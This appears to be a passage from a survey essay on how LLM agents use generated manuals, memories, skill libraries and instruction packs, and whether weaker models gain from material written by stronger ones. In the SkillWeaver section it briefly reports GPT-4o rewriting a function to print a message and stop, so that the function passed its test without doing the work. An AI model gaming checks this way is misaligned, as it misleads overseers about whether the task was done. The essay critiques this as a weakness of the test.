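GPT-4-turbo had help from AutoManual's developers. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) identifies parts of AutoManual's code that the developers tailored to ALFWorld. The code adds the agent's location and the object it is holding to each observation. An ordinary ALFWorld agent has to work these out from its earlier actions. The developers also supplied a helper function that searches a list of places for an object, opening any that are closed, and another that carries an object to its destination.

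The search function is also one of the rules in the generated manual. Chen and colleagues disclose that they gave the system one worked example and wrote a few starting rules by hand. When they removed helper functions from the example and the rules, GPT-3.5's score fell from 86.2% to 79.6%.

This criticism weakens some comparisons more than others. GPT-3.5 scored 41.9% with ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and single actions. The hand-made parts may account for some of AutoManual's 44-point lead over ReAct. The comparison with the library alone is more reliable because the same planner runs in both conditions.

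Chen and colleagues never test GPT-3.5 with a manual it wrote itself, which is a more serious problem for the question of authorship. They list their heavy reliance on GPT-4-turbo for dependable rules as a limitation, but they report no score for manuals written by a weaker model.

Sarukkai and colleagues come closest to supplying this control. They ran AutoManual on ALFWorld and got 72% with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 91% with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o mini together. Both versions learned from 36 training tasks. They don't say which model did what in the second run. If they followed AutoManual's original design, GPT-4-turbo wrote the manual and GPT-4o mini used it, so the stronger author raised the score by 19 points. But GPT-4-turbo would also have produced the runs that the manual was based on, so the gain could come from better runs as well as better writing.

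With more practice, a weaker model can do as well without a manual written by a stronger one. Sarukkai and colleagues let GPT-4o mini save its successful runs and look up similar ones at each step. It scored 73% when it started with 18 example runs by people, 84% after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. The best version, which also selected the most useful runs, scored 93%. That matches the result with GPT-4-turbo's manual, without the tailored observations and functions, but it took almost 100 times as many training tasks. A strong author is therefore more useful when practice tasks are scarce.

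For comparison, Chen and colleagues built their own version of ExpeL, a method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023 for drawing general insights from past runs. GPT-3.5 produced the runs, GPT-4-turbo extracted the insights, and GPT-3.5 used them on new tasks. In AutoManual, the strong model also produced the runs.

ExpeL raised GPT-3.5's score on ALFWorld from ReAct's 41.9% to 52.2%. With GPT-4-turbo in every role, the score rose only from 76.8% to 79.2%. GPT-3.5's 10.3-point gain is less than two standard errors by the simple formula, and its scores improved on four types of task but fell on two. The gain is also much smaller than AutoManual's, which could mean that the quality of the runs matters more than the quality of the writing. But ExpeL's insights are also vaguer, nobody tries them out before the test, and its agent chooses one action at a time instead of writing code, so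 the comparison can't show which difference explains the smaller gain.

### Stored runs and scripts

A system can also store the runs themselves instead of a manual. In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied how best to build, retrieve and update such a procedural memory. They compared three ways of building it from correct runs in the training set: keeping each run in full, having the model summarise it as a script of general steps, and storing both. For a new task, the system retrieves the memories that best match the task description, or keywords from it, and adds them to the prompt.

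These are the success rates on the ALFWorld test set:

| Memory | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
| Script | 56.4 | 53.6 | 61.9 |
| Full run | 74.3 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Both | 77.9 | 74.7 | 77.2 |

Fang and colleagues' results on ALFWorld suggest that full runs generalise better than scripts, although the researchers conclude the opposite. For all three models, full runs beat scripts on the test set. Scores also fell from the development set to the test set with scripts but rose with full runs. Storing both gave the best results, and GPT-4o then needed an average of 15 steps per task instead of 24.

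These gains are large partly because the starting point is low. GPT-4o scores 42% here without memory, while Sarukkai and colleagues report 88% for the same model on ALFWorld before it had saved any of its own runs. Their agent could consult 18 example runs by people, which probably explains much of the difference. A few good examples may therefore provide much of the benefit of a memory, and gains from different papers on this benchmark are hard to compare.

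Memory helps less on TravelPlanner, where an agent plans a trip using search tools. The benchmark scores the plan for common sense and for hard constraints, such as the traveller's budget. With both scripts and full runs in memory, GPT-4o's common-sense score rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its hard-constraint score fell from 12.9 to 9.8. Claude's hard-constraint score also fell slightly, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 7.3 to 14.2. An earlier trip can show the agent what a sensible plan looks like, but the earlier traveller had a different budget.

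The choice of memory made only a modest difference. With full runs, GPT-4o's common-sense score reached 74.6 when the system picked memories at random and 76.0 when it matched them by keywords. Random memories gave about two thirds of the gain, perhaps because any finished plan shows the model how to approach the task. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o did better with more memories in the prompt, but too many made it worse.

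To update the stored memories, Fang and colleagues tried adding every new run, adding only successful runs, and rewriting a memory after it led to a failure. Rewriting worked best. On ALFWorld with GPT-4o, the full system also outperformed ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts workflows from past runs.

The test with a weaker model takes up only one chart and a few sentences of the paper. Fang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, the memory that GPT-4o had built. On TravelPlanner, this raised the smaller model's completion rate by 5% and cut the average task by 1.6 steps. It is unclear whether the 5% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Fang and colleagues mention similar improvements on ALFWorld but give no figures.

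The paper doesn't compare GPT-4o's memory with one that Qwen2.5-14B built for itself, so the result can't show that Qwen2.5-14B needed a memory written by GPT-4o. Results from the larger Qwen model give some reason to doubt that it did. By the paper's description, each model summarised the training runs itself, and Qwen2.5-72B gained 20.6 points on ALFWorld from its own scripts, while GPT-4o gained 14.3 from its own. A weaker model may write good enough scripts when correct runs are already available, but whether this holds for a model with 14 billion parameters is unknown.

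## Web agents: generated functions and written workflows

In *SkillWeaver* (2025), Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues gave a weaker model a skill library written by a stronger one, which the Voyager experiments had not done with GPT-4's library. GPT-4o explored each website and wrote a library of functions for it, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, then used the same library. In the other main studies of web skills from 2024 and 2025, each model used only skills it had written itself.

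### How GPT-4o learns a website

GPT-4o explores each site for 160 iterations. In each one, it either attempts a new skill or tests an existing one. To propose a skill, it looks at a screenshot and the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and boxes. It lists shortcuts a user might want, rates each for usefulness and for the number of clicks it would save, and picks the one with the highest total. It invents these practice tasks without drawing on the benchmark's questions.

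The agent then practises the skill on the site. In another call, the model judges from the record of actions and the screenshots whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, GPT-4o turns the run into a Python function that controls the browser through the Playwright library. The system then tests the function with arguments that GPT-4o makes up, and GPT-4o repairs the function if it fails.

This function, condensed and lightly rewritten, deletes old branches of a project on GitLab, a site for software developers:

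```python
async def delete_merged_branches(page, project_path):
    await page.goto(f"/{project_path}/-/branches")
    # open the confirmation dialog
    button = page.get_by_role("button", name="Delete merged branches")
    await button.click()
    dialog = page.get_by_role("dialog", name="Delete all merged branches?")
    await dialog.get_by_role("textbox").fill("delete")
    await dialog.get_by_role("button", name="Delete merged branches").click()
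```

An earlier version looked for a text box anywhere on the page. The page had two, the site's search box and the box for confirming the deletion, so Playwright stopped with an error. GPT-4o fixed this by making the code look only inside the dialog.

Each function comes with a description and a log of earlier uses, including failed ones. For each new task, the model picks the functions that could help, and the harness adds their names, arguments and descriptions to the prompt.

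These tests are weaker than the unit tests for the puzzles, because a function passes as long as it runs without an error. One function for updating a shop's stock passed because GPT-4o had rewritten it to print a message and stop whenever a button was missing. The system also couldn't test a function for adding people to a project, because it had no real email addresses to try.

### GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o's library

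Zheng and colleagues tested the libraries on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites where a program checks whether the agent has completed each task. The five sites are GitLab, a map, a shop, the content management system (CMS) behind a shop, and a forum modelled on Reddit. For the weaker agent, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and changed nothing else. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

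| Site | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with library | Gain (points) | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with library | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 2.8 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| Map | 109 | 10.3 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 6.4 |
| Shopping | 187 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 5.3 | 19.8 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| CMS | 182 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 7.1 |
| Reddit | 106 | 18.9 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 37.7 | 50.0 | 12.3 |
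| Average | 764 | 9.2 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 7.2 |

The library helped both models on every site. By the simple formula, each average gain is about three standard errors, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o-mini still fails six out of seven tasks, and its 4.9-point gain is much smaller than the 57 points GPT-3.5 gained on the puzzles. A web function usually covers only part of a task, and the agent has to work out the rest.

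With the library, GPT-4o-mini closes about 37% of its original gap to GPT-4o. The share ranges from 24% on GitLab to 66% on the shopping site. GPT-4o-mini still scores below GPT-4o working without the library on all five sites.

Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini with the library beats a WebArena agent based on GPT-4o. That agent is older and has a weaker harness. It scored 12.3%, while GPT-4o without skills scored 22.6% in SkillWeaver's own harness. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a library can make up for a weaker model.

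### Who benefits more

SkillWeaver's headline claim is that weaker agents benefit particularly from functions written by stronger ones. Whether this holds depends on how one measures the gain:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without the library, out of 764 | 70 | 173 |
| Tasks completed with the library | 108 | 228 |
| Percentage-point gain | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Relative gain | 54.3% | 31.8% |
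| Net share of earlier failures turned into successes | 5.5% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, has the larger relative gain only because it started so low. GPT-4o gained as many points as GPT-4o-mini on the map and more on the other four sites, and the gap between the two models grew from 13.4 points to 15.7. On the CMS, where the contrast is clearest, GPT-4o-mini completed 14 tasks instead of 6, which raised its score by 133%, the largest relative gain on any of the WebArena sites. GPT-4o completed 13 more tasks there, but its score rose by only 38%.

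The experiment shows that both models benefited, but neither model's lead is large enough to establish which benefited more. The 2.3-point difference between their average gains is less than one standard error by the simple formula, and so is the difference between their relative gains.

The task counts in the table are not in the paper, but are calculated from the percentages for each site and the number of tasks there. The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini's relative gain as 54.3%, while the average cell in its results table gives 45%. The task counts rise from 70 to 108, a gain of 54.3%, so the 45% looks like a mistake. The abstract's "up to 54.3%" is also misleading, because this is the average gain, not the largest. The project's web page repeats the 45% and lists the paper as under review, and the research group's list of papers still has it as a preprint, so there is no sign of a corrected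 version.

A more serious gap is that the study never had GPT-4o-mini explore the sites and write its own library. GPT-4o completed the successful runs and wrote the skills, so the study tests only two of the four author-executor pairings. GPT-4o-mini would probably have found fewer skills, since it would have had to complete each one before writing it down. But it might have managed the easier shortcuts, and nobody knows how much of the 4.9 points those would have provided. GPT-4o also gained from its own library, which shows that an executor can benefit without a stronger author. This is a partial exception to the finding in *The Tool Illusion* that generated web tools mainly help models weaker than their author.

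GPT-4o's functions also compare fairly well with human-written ones. When Zheng and colleagues instead gave the agent the official functions from the sites' documentation, it did about as well on the forum and the shopping site, but better on GitLab and the map, where the official functions cover much more.

### When the model misuses a function

Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of failure, both with examples from the recipe site Cookpad. In the first, the agent doesn't pick the right function. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, the agent never called its function for searching by type of cuisine, which would have found one.

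In the second kind of failure, the agent calls the right function with the wrong argument. When asked for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it searched Cookpad for "chocolate chip, -nuts". Many search engines exclude a word that follows a minus sign, but Cookpad's doesn't. The project page suggests that the function's description could have included this. A more careful author could therefore prevent some of these failures, but a warning in the description wouldn't help an agent that never calls the function.

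The researchers say both problems are worse for weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, but they don't count how often either occurs. That makes it hard to tell whether GPT-4o-mini gained few points because it misused the functions or because it failed at the rest of the task.

On 57 tasks across four live websites, using functions it had written itself raised GPT-4o's score from 40.2% to 56.2%. On the car-buying site, its score stayed at one task in nine. The functions helped it reach the right final page in four of the nine tasks, but it still failed at the last steps, which required it to understand the page's content. There are no live-site results for GPT-4o-mini.

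### Workflows in Agent Workflow Memory

Unlike a function, a written workflow shows the executor the individual steps. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had models write workflows from earlier runs and add them to their own prompts. Each workflow has a short description of its goal and a series of steps. A step describes the state of the page, gives the reasoning and ends with an action.

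The model looks for parts of a run that are likely to come up again. From a run in which the agent bought dry cat food on Amazon, it might extract a workflow for finding a product, with "dry cat food" replaced by a placeholder. This workflow from a shopping site, printed in a later study and slightly condensed here, covers two such parts at once:

```
Task: Search for a product and add it to wish list
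fill(621, {product_name})    # enter the name in the search box
click(478)                   # click the search button
click({product_link})        # open the product page
click(1769)                  # click "Add to Wish List"
```

The numbers identify elements on the page where the run took place. Another workflow from the same site uses 565 for the search box, so the executor can't just copy the actions. It has to read the comment and find the box on the current page.

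In the offline version, the runs are demonstrations from a training set, which the model reads before the test. In the online version, the agent starts with no workflows and works through the test tasks one by one. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded, and if so, the agent writes workflows from it for later tasks. The agent doesn't see the correct answers, but it can learn from tasks very similar to the next one.

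On WebArena, where only the online method is possible, GPT-4 scored 35.5% with workflows. BrowserGym, the best earlier agent without human-written workflows, scored 23.5%, but it read the page's HTML, which the workflow agent didn't. A version of BrowserGym without the HTML scored 15.0% according to the paper, though its scores on the five sites average about 19%. The gain is therefore 12 to 20.5 points, depending on the baseline. The workflow agent also scored slightly higher than SteP (33.0%), an agent with 14 workflows that experts wrote for this benchmark.

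Many WebArena tasks share a template, such as the same question about different products, which could make the gain look more general than it is. To check, Wang, Mao and colleagues kept only one task from each template. GPT-4 still scored 33.2% with workflows, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym without the HTML, so the workflows helped even when the tasks weren't near copies of each other.

Mind2Web is a benchmark of recorded tasks on real websites, where the agent has to predict the next step. With offline workflows, GPT-3.5 predicted 34.6% of steps correctly, compared with 30.6% for Synapse, a method that shows the model whole example runs. GPT-4 predicted 45.1% correctly, compared with 36.2% for MindAct, a method without workflows. The baselines differ, so these two gains can't show which model benefited more. Against MindAct, GPT-3.5's gain is 17.2 points instead of 4.0. Both models completed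 fewer than 5% of tasks, which require every step to be right.

### A simple program as the author

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each used only workflows they had written themselves, so the paper does not test whether one model can use another's. The results suggest that a weaker model can write useful workflows when the training set supplies correct runs, as Qwen2.5-72B did with its own scripts in Memp.

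Another experiment by Wang, Mao and colleagues bears on how much it matters who writes the workflows. They replaced the model that writes them with a simple program, which keeps one run for each distinct sequence of actions and removes the steps that don't work. On WebArena, GPT-4 scored 35.6% with the program's workflows and 35.5% with its own. On Mind2Web, it predicted 43.4% of steps correctly with the program's workflows and 45.1% with its own.

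On WebArena, nearly all the benefit seems to have come from having successful runs to follow. GPT-4's writing made little difference except to save 0.4 steps per task. This suggests that which model completed the runs matters more than which model wrote the workflows. If the same is true for a weaker executor, a strong model could help it just by completing some tasks first. Nobody tested that here, and a weaker executor may depend more on clear writing.

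The one case of mixed authorship also shows little effect. GPT-3.5 reworded the actions in the workflows as plain English, for example changing a command to click an element into an instruction to click the submit button. With the reworded workflows, GPT-4 predicted 45.4% of steps correctly, up from 45.1%, but completed 3.6% of whole tasks, down from 4.8%. GPT-3.5 only had to rephrase steps that were already correct, which is much easier than working out a procedure.

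### Functions and workflows compared

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared generated functions with written workflows in one harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the skills, used them and judged the runs, so this study doesn't test transfer between models either. On WebArena, Claude scored 32.7% without skills, 36.3% with written workflows and 40.4% with functions.

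Claude gained 3.6 points from workflows, much less than the gain of at least 12 points that GPT-4 got from the same method. Claude without workflows scored nearly as well as GPT-4 with them, so its training may already have covered much of what the workflows contain.

The functions must pass a stricter test than SkillWeaver's. After a successful run, Claude writes a function and rewrites the run to call it. The agent then attempts the same task again, starting with the rewritten steps. The function enters the library only if the agent completes the task and every function call changes the page. The system also removes the final answer from the rewritten run, because otherwise the agent would give the right answer even if the function did nothing.

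This test may matter more than the choice between code and text. On the shopping site, Claude scored 32.6% with untested workflows and 40.1% with tested functions. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues turned the tested functions back into text, it scored 39.0%, so Claude kept most of the improvement even when it had to carry out the steps itself. With fewer than 200 tasks, however, even the 6.4-point difference between tested and untested text could be due to chance.

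Functions had a clearer advantage on longer tasks that the researchers designed. In one, the agent had to change the billing and shipping addresses after a move. Claude reached its 50-step limit without skills, but took 27 steps with workflows and 4 with functions.

But a function can't adapt to what happens while it runs. Wang, Mao and colleagues had also tried turning their workflows into functions, and found that these could fail when booking a flight. When a user types "New York", the site may show a list of nearby airports. The function continues with its fixed steps, while an agent following a written workflow can choose from the list.

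### Libraries on unfamiliar websites

A library that a strong model writes once will eventually be used on pages that model never saw. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tried functions from the simulated shop on the retailer Target's website. The search function worked, but the sorting function failed because it was written for a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar. Claude mostly detected such mismatches and avoided the affected functions. It is an open question whether a weaker model would do the same.

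*PolySkill* tries to make functions less dependent on one site. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model define functions that any shopping site should support, such as searching for a product and adding it to the cart, then write the code for each site separately. A longer skill, such as buying a product, can call these functions by name, so it works on every site that has them. The shared definitions also show which functions the agent still has to write for a new site.

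They tested the method on Mind2Web, using an automatic judge that agreed with people 85% of the time. The table gives GPT-4.1's success rates with skills it wrote itself. "Earlier functions" are those made with the method of Wang, Gandhi and colleagues. A fixed library stays the same during the test, while an updated one grows as the agent works.

| Library | New tasks | New websites | New kinds of website |
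|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| Earlier functions, fixed | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| PolySkill, fixed | 55.4 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| Earlier functions, updated | 59.4 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| PolySkill, updated | 63.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |

The fixed libraries most closely resemble what a weaker model would receive from a stronger one. The earlier functions lowered GPT-4.1's score in all three settings. PolySkill's functions raised it slightly on new tasks and new websites but lowered it on new kinds of website. Most of the benefit came from updating the library during the test, and a weaker model would need to write those updates itself or keep calling the stronger model.

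Yu and colleagues also ran SkillWeaver's method with GPT-4.1. After practice on three shopping sites, the score on WebArena's shop rose from 37.4% to 39.8%, a much smaller gain than GPT-4o's 7.4 points in the original study. Scores rose more on two real shops, from 47.3% to 64.4% on Amazon and from 60.5% to 74.2% on Target. A more capable model can still gain a lot from exploring a site, but the gain varies greatly between sites.

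Yu and colleagues tested four models, two of them open-weight, but each model wrote its own skills. They leave the sharing of skills between agents to future work. *Beyond Domains* (2026) also concerns reuse on other sites. Its method stores each skill with a sketch of the page's layout, so an agent can find skills from similar pages elsewhere.

A written procedure can go out of date too. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a procedure for finding the cheapest almonds and rice crackers, then changed the task by adding quantities or discounts. In an early trial, the model's total was $36.80 with the procedure and the correct $20.00 without it. In 24 later runs with a procedure, the model made none of the errors Cao had predicted. The model was given all the prices and discounts, which is easier than finding them on a website, so the later runs are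 only weak evidence that small models can cope with outdated skills.

The best form of skill may also depend on the model using it. In *WebXSkill* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B on WebArena with skills that the agent could either run as code or follow as guidance. GPT-5 did slightly better running them as code, while Qwen did better with guidance because it was worse at recovering when the code failed. On the puzzles, code helped weaker models by doing the work for them, but on a website, running code can leave them with an error they can't fix.

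The harness also affects these results. Agents using SkillWeaver's skills did worse than a baseline agent called MAP in the original SkillWeaver harness, but beat MAP when Wang, Wu and colleagues moved the skills into their own harness. A weak result with a library may therefore reflect how the harness presents the skills rather than how well they are written.

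## Instruction packs for coding and office work

Skills for web agents depend on the layout of particular pages, but an instruction pack can cover almost anything an agent does with files and a command line, from programming to office paperwork. Most of the evidence on packs comes from SkillsBench, which uses packs contributed by people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, has also tried having a strong model write a pack for weaker ones.

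### A pack for writing CUDA kernels

In Hugging Face's *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (2026), a team used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a CUDA kernel, a small program that runs on an Nvidia graphics processor. Claude needed a person to give it instructions, check the results and add links to documentation. The team then had the run turned into a pack of about 500 tokens, which covers how to organise the project and which settings suit a particular chip. For example, the configuration file for Nvidia's H100 must give the chip's "compute capability" as 9.0.

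The team also released a tool, upskill, that runs other models on a set of test cases with and without a pack. The scores for each model are in charts, and the text comments on only a few of them:

| Model | Success with the pack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About the same | More |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Higher | Fewer |
| gpt-oss | Apparently no higher | Not stated |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 85%, up from 40% | Not stated |
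| Claude Sonnet | 95%, up from 60% | Not stated |

The entry for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, is inferred from the team's suggestion to regenerate the pack for it. The team had also tried a simpler pack based on existing documentation. That pack helped some models but made others perform worse or use more tokens. The models that did worse are not named in the text.

The two rows with percentages come from sample output and may not be real measurements. The log for GLM-4.7-Flash begins with a line about generating a skill, but the command above it only evaluates an existing one. Another sample shows three test cases with five runs per model, and the text gives no other count of test cases. That sample's figures match a generic example in the *UPskill* documentation, except for one model's name.

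The test cases are a bigger problem. Opus wrote both the tests and the pack, and the two printed examples only check whether the answer contains a certain piece of text. One is a request for an H100 configuration file, and any answer containing "9.0" passes. A sample configuration file in the pack contains that number, so a weak model can pass by copying it. Neither example checks whether a kernel compiles or runs, so a large gain on such tests would not show that a model could write a working kernel.

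Hugging Face claims that a skill that works on weaker models will "definitely work on stronger ones", but its own result for Opus contradicts this. It reports no scores for packs written by the open models themselves, though one of the developers told a reader that the tool allows an open model to write the pack. In Hugging Face's follow-up, *Custom Kernels for All from Codex and Claude*, Claude and Codex produced working kernels with a similar pack, but both are strong agents to begin with.

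### What a good pack adds

SkillsBench has much better tests, but it measures how much models gain from a good pack, not how much it helps to have a strong model write the pack. Its contributors took the packs from public repositories or wrote them from their own experience, rather than having a strong model write them for weaker ones.

Li and colleagues received 400 proposed tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours, and 28 would take longer. A program checks whether the agent has passed. The latest results cover 18 configurations, each a model in a particular harness. Each configuration attempted every task three times in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs.

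All 18 configurations scored higher with packs. The average score rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for the open-weight model GLM 5.1.

The average gain probably overstates what a pack would add to ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which packs made no measurable difference. Almost half of the total gain also comes from the ten tasks where packs helped most. Success rates on those tasks rose by 67 points on average, and on one of them, an intrusion-detection task, the rate rose from zero to 81.5%. The average gain on the other 77 tasks was about 10 points.

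On 13 tasks, the packs lowered the score. The largest drop was 7.4 points, a difference of only 4 runs out of the 54 in each condition, which could be due to chance. Still, the researchers found plausible causes when they compared runs with and without packs. Some packs prescribed a needlessly complicated method or replaced a better one that the model would have used. Others called for a solver that the agent couldn't debug.

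### Larger and smaller models

The table pairs models from the same developer, all run in a harness called OpenHands. The developers don't publish the sizes of most of these models, so "smaller" here means from a cheaper product line.

| Developer | Larger model | Without | With | Gain (points) | Smaller model | Without | With | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 |
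| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 | V4 Flash | 27.5 | 44.7 | 17.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 13.6 |

In three of the four pairs, the larger model gained more points. But across all 15 models in OpenHands, the five with the highest scores without packs gained the least, an average of 12.3 points, compared with 18.9 for the middle five and 16.0 for the lowest five. The strongest models may have gained less because they already knew more of what the packs contain. The lowest group's average would be 19.0 without Flash Lite, the weakest model, which could barely use the packs.

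Some smaller models with packs match larger models without them. Li and colleagues point to MiniMax M2.7, which scored 34.9% with packs, compared with 32.7% for GLM 5.1 and 29.7% for MiniMax M3 without packs. On 87 tasks, the 2.2-point lead over GLM could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 with packs (47.2%) also scored higher than Opus 4.7 without them (42.1%). However, GPT-5.4 Mini closed only 53% of the gap to the larger model in its row, and Flash Lite only 23%. When the larger models also get packs, the smaller ones no longer match them. GLM 5.1 scored 58.4% with packs, far ahead of M2.7.

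Models gained more from the packs in their developers' own harnesses than in OpenHands. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, though its scores without packs were almost the same in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8 points in Google's harness and 19.0 in OpenHands, and GPT-5.5 gained 19.7 in Codex and 15.8 in OpenHands. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore reflect how well each one works with OpenHands.

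The evaluation company Vals AI has run SkillsBench itself and concludes that packs help strong and weak models alike. Ten models it lists gained between 17.6 and 25.4 points. Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points, compared with 13.6 in the original study, so results can differ considerably even for the same model on the same benchmark.

### Gains by type of work

The gains also vary widely between fields. These are averages over all 18 configurations:

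| Field | Gain (points) | With packs | Without packs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3 | 19.1 | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2 | 37.6 | 16 |
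| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4 | 45.7 | 8 |

Packs help relatively little with office work and software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less from packs in fields their training already covers well. That would explain the low gain in software engineering, but not why packs help less with office work than with natural science, since models score about the same in both without packs. Each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so one or two unusual tasks can also shift its average considerably.

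The most helpful packs contained details that an agent couldn't easily work out for itself, such as scripts with suitable default settings, the right source for some data, and the exact format required for the output file.

### Packs that models write for themselves

In the first version of SkillsBench, agents with packs they had written themselves scored 1.3 points below agents with no packs. Li and colleagues have since rerun this condition on three configurations and found larger drops from baseline: 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness.

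Models may still be able to write useful packs despite these losses. In some runs, the agent never found the pack. In others, the agent put effort into writing packs that should have gone into the task, or it confidently wrote incorrect instructions. The agents also had to write their packs before solving anything, whereas Claude wrote the CUDA pack after building a kernel with help. All three models are strong, so the test doesn't show whether a weak model would do better with a strong model's pack than with its own.

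### When the agent has to find the pack

In the main SkillsBench test, the agent doesn't have to search for packs because the right ones are already installed. The packs may also fit the tasks unusually well. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* gives the example of a task to find which river stations flooded on which days. One pack explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third has code for counting flood days. Together they come close to a full solution. Li and colleagues forbid packs that contain answers, but a pack can follow that rule and still fit one task much better than anything a user would normally find.

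The researchers tested less favourable conditions on 84 of the tasks, using three models, each in a different harness. They collected 34,198 public packs for the agents to search. When an agent searched, it picked five. In the test with distractors, the agent had the right packs plus enough others to make five. The scores are percentages of tasks passed. Kimi's score with distractors appears only in a chart.

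| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right packs, told to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Right packs, free choice | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Right packs mixed with distractors | 43.5 | – | 33.7 |
| Search, right packs in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search, right packs removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No packs | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain shrank at each step, from 20 points when it had to load the right packs to 15.8 when it could choose, 8.1 when there were distractors and 4.7 when it had to search. It opened all the right packs in only 49% of runs when it could choose and in 31% when there were distractors. Qwen lost 9.6 points when it could choose, while the choice made no difference for Kimi.

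Li and colleagues had concluded that finding packs is usually not the main obstacle, because agents often opened a pack and failed anyway. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues counted any run in which the agent opened at least one of the task's packs, and an agent that opens only one of the three flood packs still lacks part of the method. Kimi's results also show that opening packs isn't enough. With free choice, Kimi opened at least one pack in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but gained about the same number of points.

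The search misses many of the right packs. In a separate test, the researchers measured what share of the right packs appeared in the top five results. Matching the task description against the packs' names and descriptions found 47.0%. Claude found 65.5% when it wrote its own queries, looked at the results and searched again, but only 26.6% when it could search by keyword alone, because relevant packs often use different words from the task. Searching all published packs would be harder still, since there are about two million by Li and colleagues' count, which includes some duplicates.

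### Do weaker models lose more?

The researchers conclude that unsuitable packs hurt weaker models more. When the right packs were removed from the collection, Kimi scored 2 points below its baseline and Qwen 0.8 points below, while Claude stayed 3 points above its own. Claude opened a pack in only 16% of these runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen, so it may have been better at ignoring packs that wouldn't help. But losses as small as Kimi's and Qwen's could easily be chance on 84 tasks. The models also didn't all run in the same harness, and the harness affects how often a model opens packs.

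When the collection they searched included the right packs, the weaker models kept more of their gains than Claude did. Claude kept 30% of the gain it had when choosing freely among the right packs, while Qwen kept 56% and Kimi 68%. These results don't show that weaker models generally lose more when they have to search. None of the three models is small (Qwen has 397 billion parameters), so models that run on a laptop could behave differently.

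The researchers then let each model improve the packs it had found. In one version, the agent first attempted the task, decided which packs had been useful and combined them into a new set. When the collection included the right packs, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Kimi may have misjudged which packs were useful, since it had no access to the official test.

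This method did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that wasn't designed around packs:

| Packs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| Found by search | 61.4 | 50.6 | 44.2 |
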